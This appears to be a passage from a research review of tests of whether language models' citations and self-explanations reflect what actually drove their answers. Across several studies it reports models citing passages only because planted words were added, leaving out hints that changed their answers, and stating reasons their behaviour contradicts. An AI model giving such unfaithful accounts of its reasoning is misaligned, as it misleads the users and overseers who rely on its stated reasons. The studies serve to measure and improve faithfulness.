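Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model built to answer from documents. They asked it real questions with five passages each, copied a statement of a few words from the answer, appended it to a different passage, and asked again. Among the answers that repeated the statement, 12% cited the altered passage when it came from a random document. The figure was 57% when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

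Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added the missing control:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage, with planted words) − P(cites the passage, without them)

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. For relevant but uncited passages, the attributable rate was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one based on web pages.

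The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, all of the answers cited such a passage somewhere. After the planting, 79% to 90% did, so this high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None of them moved its citations significantly less often than the original model, and one moved them significantly more often on the web-based questions. This is not very surprising, because the rewards did not depend on whether a citation was faithful. The experiment could have missed improvements smaller than about seven percentage points.

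Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for the moved citations. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, the model may cite it just because it was told to answer from the passages. Planting also tests how the model chooses a citation, which may be separate from how it found the answer. The model could have taken Ledger's name from the right article in both runs and cited the wrong passage only in the second.

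Removing the cited evidence is a more direct test of whether a model depends on it. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) applied this test to an agent that explores a graph of linked people, places and things, using 25 questions that the model could not answer without the graph. Removing the items that the agent had cited lowered accuracy from 76% to 36%, while removing the same number of random items raised it to 84%. The answer changed in 76% of cases after the cited items were removed and in about 31% after random removal, so the agent did rely on the evidence it cited.

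The agent visited about twelve items per question and cited about two. Terrenzi and colleagues argue that the uncited items also influenced its answers, because accuracy fell to 68% without them. That is a drop of two correct answers out of 25, which could easily be chance. A stronger result comes from a version that had to submit its evidence before answering. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 28% when the graph contained only the items it had cited. The cited items alone were often not enough, although the agent may also have had trouble exploring such a sparse graph.

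Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, describe a similar mismatch, which they call the "citation-influence gap". For a question about the nationality of two film directors, they removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. One cited document had little influence on the output, while seven uncited ones changed it. Their method makes such a gap almost inevitable, because it allows at most two citations but sets the threshold for influence so that about half the documents pass. With ten documents, several influential ones must therefore go uncited.

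### When the model could answer from memory

Stored knowledge makes all these tests harder to interpret. If a model learned during training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it can give the same answer with or without the passage. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) found that leave-one-out scores identified human-marked evidence less well than their own method when the model could answer without the text, or when the text contained the evidence twice. But a low leave-one-out score may be accurate in such cases, since removing the passage made little difference. Cheng and colleagues say they want to find evidence relevant to the question, whether or not it influenced the model.

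Memory can account for much of a model's performance on tasks that seem to require searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested several models on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions meant for agents that search the web. With all tools switched off and four attempts per question, one model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly. The study then gave the agents a search tool but removed every document that supported the correct answer. Average performance fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with the restricted search tool.

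*LiveBrowseComp* presents this as evidence that agents mainly use search to confirm their own guesses, and do badly when they find no confirmation. Over half of the agents' search queries started from ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. But some of the remaining documents looked relevant and were misleading. They could also have led an agent that trusted what it read to drop a correct answer, much as Yang and colleagues' models did. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, though removing the misleading documents as well would help to do so.

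One remedy is to ask about things the model cannot have learned. *LiveBrowseComp* introduced 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model tested scored below 2% without tools, and scores with search were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People needed similar effort for both sets, so the new questions were probably not much harder in themselves. Terrenzi and colleagues instead excluded questions the model had answered unaided. This takes less work but is less thorough, because a model that fails once without help may still have partial knowledge.

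Both remedies test questions where the model needs the evidence, but in everyday use the passage and the model's memory often agree. Replacing "Berlin" with "Lisbon" in the passage makes them conflict, so the model has to choose between them. If it answers "Lisbon", it can follow the passage, but it may still have answered from memory when the passage said "Berlin". If it still answers "Berlin", it may have read the altered passage and answered from memory anyway.

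## Tests of explanations that models write about themselves

Large language models can write their own rationales. A model asked why it called the film review positive may list "superb", "moving" and "triumph", or write a sentence about the acting. Such a self-explanation takes one extra prompt, so it needs much less computation than leave-one-out scoring. But the model may name the words a person would name instead of the words it relied on. Testers therefore treat the self-explanation as a prediction of how the model will respond to a changed input, and then change the input to check the prediction.

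### Removing the words a model names

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, adapted the removal test to chat models, many of which give users a label but no probability:

1. Ask the model to classify a text as positive, negative, neutral or unknown.
2. Ask it to list the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment.
3. Replace those words with the marker "REDACTED".
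4. Start a new conversation, so that the earlier exchange cannot influence the answer, and ask for a classification again.

The explanation passes if the model now answers "unknown". Results depended heavily on the model and the task. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters did well on simple artificial questions and on judging whether one text implies another, but poorly on film reviews. The much smaller Mistral did far better on those reviews than the four other models.

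Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two Tulu-2 models for the single most important word in a text and counted how often redacting it changed the label. Depending on the model and task, the label changed for only 12% to 25% of texts. In a sample of tweets, redacting the word chosen by the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model changed the label 12% of the time, while redacting the word with the highest leave-one-out score changed it 34% of the time. That 34% should be close to the maximum for any single word, since many tweets keep their label whichever word is removed, so the model's 12% is less poor than it looks. Doi and colleagues then trained the models to name the words that leave-one-out scoring had picked. The smaller model's rate on tweets rose to 30%, and scores improved in five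 of the six combinations of model and task.

Newer models have similar problems. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B whether pairs of database records described the same thing, and which fields mattered most. Each model's ranking of the fields changed with the style of prompt. Kendall's τ between rankings from different prompt styles was often below 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Attribution methods designed for entity resolution did better in removal tests than the models' own rankings. But these methods, like LIME, work by altering the input, so a removal test favours them.

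### Asking for an edit that changes the answer

A model can also explain its decision by editing the input. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, Llama 2 rejected a job applicant and was then asked to change at most five words of the CV so that it would accept the applicant. It replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. In a new conversation it accepted the edited CV, which suggests that the degree was the reason for the rejection.

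Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this test on ERASER's Movie Reviews and e-SNLI with ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to reverse its own label, and classified the result. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Each doubling in size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the success rate. The six doublings from 1 billion to 64 billion parameters add up to 72 points, so the trend cannot continue much further.

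Larger models also made more of their edits inside the evidence that ERASER's annotators had marked. But when the prompt told models to identify the key evidence before editing, their edits matched the human rationales better and changed the label less often, so the instruction made the explanations more plausible but, by this test, less faithful.

A model can pass the test without using any information about its own workings. Replacing the praise in a film review with criticism will change the label that almost any good classifier gives. Larger models are better at writing such edits and at classifying the result, which could explain much of the trend. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could succeed by imitating people at both steps. A useful control would test the same classifier on edits written by a different model of similar ability.

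The size of the edit also matters. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested frontier models on predictions from tables of data. The models' edits almost always changed the prediction, but revealed little about where the decision boundary was. When the prompt asked for the smallest edit that would change the prediction, most edits failed to change it. For example, if a model refuses loans to people who earn less than $40,000, raising an applicant's income from $30,000 to $200,000 changes the decision but reveals little about the threshold, while raising it to $35,000 does not change the decision.

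A model's edits can also conflict with its ranking of what matters. Teofili and colleagues found that only about a third of the fields ChatGPT-5 edited were among those it had ranked highest. For individual words, the overlap was 1% to 2%.

### Adding a factor and looking for it in the explanation

Explanations in prose often use words that do not appear in the input, so a tester cannot delete those words from the input. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) instead inserted words into the input until the model's answer changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned them. One pair of sentences described a man in a black suit and "a tall person in a suit". Changing the second to "a blue suit" changed the model's answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention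 the color. They found an omission like this for 31% to 59% of texts, depending on the model and dataset. They caution that an inserted word may sometimes affect the answer indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the text.

A model could always pass this check by repeating its whole input, so *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* also includes insertions that had no effect. Its score is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that mentions every insertion or none of them scores 0. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B started near 0. Reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between the two values raised the score to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a task outside the training data. Another form of training taught the models to predict whether an insertion had changed their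 answer, but they still failed to mention the insertion in their explanations.

Users can also influence a model's answer by hinting at the one they prefer. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options" to 2,000 multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B mentioned the hint 22.5% of the time and Gemma-4-12B 12.0% of the time. These rates are adjusted for answers that changed by chance.

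Their remedy is to delete everything that the explanation does not credit and ask the question again, so that an unmentioned hint cannot affect the final answer. Luo and colleagues also measured the correlation between each part's effect on the answer and how often the explanations credited it. For questions on which the hint had changed the answer, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. The procedure makes the answer fit the explanation, so it does not explain why the model gave its original answer.

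Random insertions can produce text that nobody would write. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids this by using real cases that differ in one or two features, such as two patients' records. A second model sees the answer for one patient and predicts the answer for the other, with and without the explanation:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

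If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 25%. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Self-explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This comparison is better evidence of self-knowledge than a successful edit, because it uses other models' explanations as a control.

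Still, about 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and wrote that it would not take active measures. But when the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men. The gain increased with model size among small open models but showed no clear trend among proprietary ones, so the benefit of size that Kalyvas and colleagues found may also level off.

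### Editing written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Removing steps, as Basu and Chakraborty did with ICE, can make an answer worse without showing whether the model followed those steps. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, therefore chose tasks in which the steps determine the answer. To grade a chemistry answer, for example, the model marks each item on a list as true or false, and the items' weights add up to the grade. The researchers corrected a wrong item or altered a correct one, with each edit implying exactly one new grade, and then asked the model for the grade again.

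They tested 12 models on four tasks. The table shows how often the final answer matched the steps before the edit, after the edit, and both times.

| Task | Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 0.85 / 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.77 / 0.64 |
| Checking claims | 0.85 / 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.81 / 0.74 / 0.59 |
| Checking statements against tables | 0.57 / 0.71 / 0.47 | 0.47 / 0.64 / 0.35 |
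| Predicting the output of code | 0.66 / 0.27 / 0.24 | 0.60 / 0.47 / 0.43 |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the gap between how often a model matches its steps before the edit and how often it matches them both before and after. This gap averaged roughly 20 points on three of the four tasks, but it overstates the problem, because even a model that only makes occasional random errors will match twice less often than once. On the chemistry task, Qwen matched its steps as often after the edit as before. The code task gives stronger evidence, because matching fell from 0.66 to 0.27. A capable model can work out the output from the code itself, so it can ignore an altered step.

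When an external program calculated the answer and the model only had to pass on the steps, the gap usually fell below 3 points. This suggests many failures came from difficulty with the calculation, although the program also prevented shortcuts like the one on the code task. Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, but the corrections came from cases the model had already got wrong, which may have been harder.

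In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed arguments into the reasoning of 12 open models and judged 49.7% of the outputs unfaithful. Most of these failed because their reasoning, explanation and answer were inconsistent with one another. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

### Text edits compared with changes inside the model

All these tests compare outputs. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that they measure whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether its explanation describes the model's internal process.

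Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared a text edit with a change to the internal process. Their prompts listed facts about made-up words, and each question required two to six lookups in a row. The model wrote down the result of each lookup. For every step, the researchers also prepared a version with one fact changed, which led to a different result and a known new answer. They then intervened on the original run in two ways:

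- **Text edit:** they replaced the word in the written step and let the model continue.
- **Activation patch:** they left the written word alone but replaced the model's internal vectors at that position with vectors from the altered version.

An intervention succeeded only if the model gave the predicted new answer. For Qwen3-4B, text edits succeeded in 88.2% of cases and activation patches in 76.9%. On the same items, the difference was 11.4 points. Only the text edit worked for 111 items, and only the patch for 14. The gap was 20.2 points for questions with two lookups and 6.6 for those with six. Patches at random positions succeeded 11.3% of the time, so the written steps affected the model's answers.

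Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the written steps, and that testers should treat the results as upper bounds. After an edit, the model may reread the altered step and respond to it. Tests that alter the input have the same weakness, because the model reads a different text and may process it differently.

ERASER's scores are probably more vulnerable, because they count any fall in the original label's probability. In the patching experiment, up to 19% of patches changed the answer to something other than the predicted one. A removal score would count such disruption as evidence of use. But comprehensiveness isn't a strict upper bound, because redundant evidence can make it too low, as in the OR model.

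The experiment edited written reasoning, not evidence in the input, so applying its result to ERASER is an inference. It used a synthetic lookup task and only two small models (1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters). Even when the researchers patched the underlying fact in the prompt, the answer changed as predicted in only 83% of cases, so some of the 11-point gap may come from failed patches rather than from text edits exaggerating the effect.

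### Are removal tests unreliable for large language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that removal tests do not suit large language models, mainly because outputs vary between runs, small prompt changes can alter the answer, models can answer from stored knowledge, and unnatural inputs can cause refusals. They link these problems to Jacovi and Goldberg's three assumptions. The problems are real, but testers can address each of them.

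A model's output can vary even when its input does not, and repeated sampling separates this random variation from the effect of an edit. In an example that Luo and colleagues take from earlier work, GPT-3.5 chose between two nursing candidates 100 times. It picked the man 26% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it picked the same candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Chance is very unlikely to explain this shift, and the model's explanations never gave gender as a reason. Herrewijnen and colleagues connect the problem of varying outputs to the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, but a removal test of a single model does not need that assumption.

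Testers can check whether a result depends on the wording of the prompt by repeating the test with several prompts, as Madsen and colleagues did. Their variations made little difference for Llama 2, but other models may be less stable. Testers also need to know whether any edit of the same size would have changed the answer. Rastogi (2026) controlled for this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Llama-3.1-8B had to say which film's director died later, and it rejected one film, saying that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, the model switched to that film. Adding an unrelated sentence of similar length did not have this effect.

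Across 387 items and three models, cases in which only the relevant sentence changed the choice were about 3.6 times as common as cases in which only the unrelated one did. The reported uncertainty implies counts of 25 and 7. The result did not replicate in three other models. Unrelated sentences also attracted more choices when Rastogi added them to the rejected option than when they were added to an option the model had not mentioned. Without the unrelated sentences as a control, a tester could have mistaken this effect of position for evidence that the stated reason mattered.

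**Stored knowledge.** If a model names some words as its reason and gives the same answer without them, it may have answered from memory. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that this can be evidence against the explanation. But the answer could also stay the same because the input contains redundant evidence. Made-up words, like those in the lookup task, rule out memorised facts. For ordinary questions, testers can put a different answer in the text, as in the example of Berlin and Lisbon.

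Offering "unknown" as an answer lets the model report that information is missing. But a model may choose it merely because the text contains redactions, so testers should also redact the same number of random words for comparison. More natural edits can avoid the gaps. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compared two ways of disturbing the input when a small Gemma 2 model had to spot an illogical statement. Adding random noise to the word vectors made both answers about equally likely. Swapping in words that made the statement logical reversed the model's preference, as it should.

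Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people make decisions, but they also accept that acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe. A doctor or loan officer who relies on a model's stated reasons therefore still needs a test of whether those reasons affected the answer.
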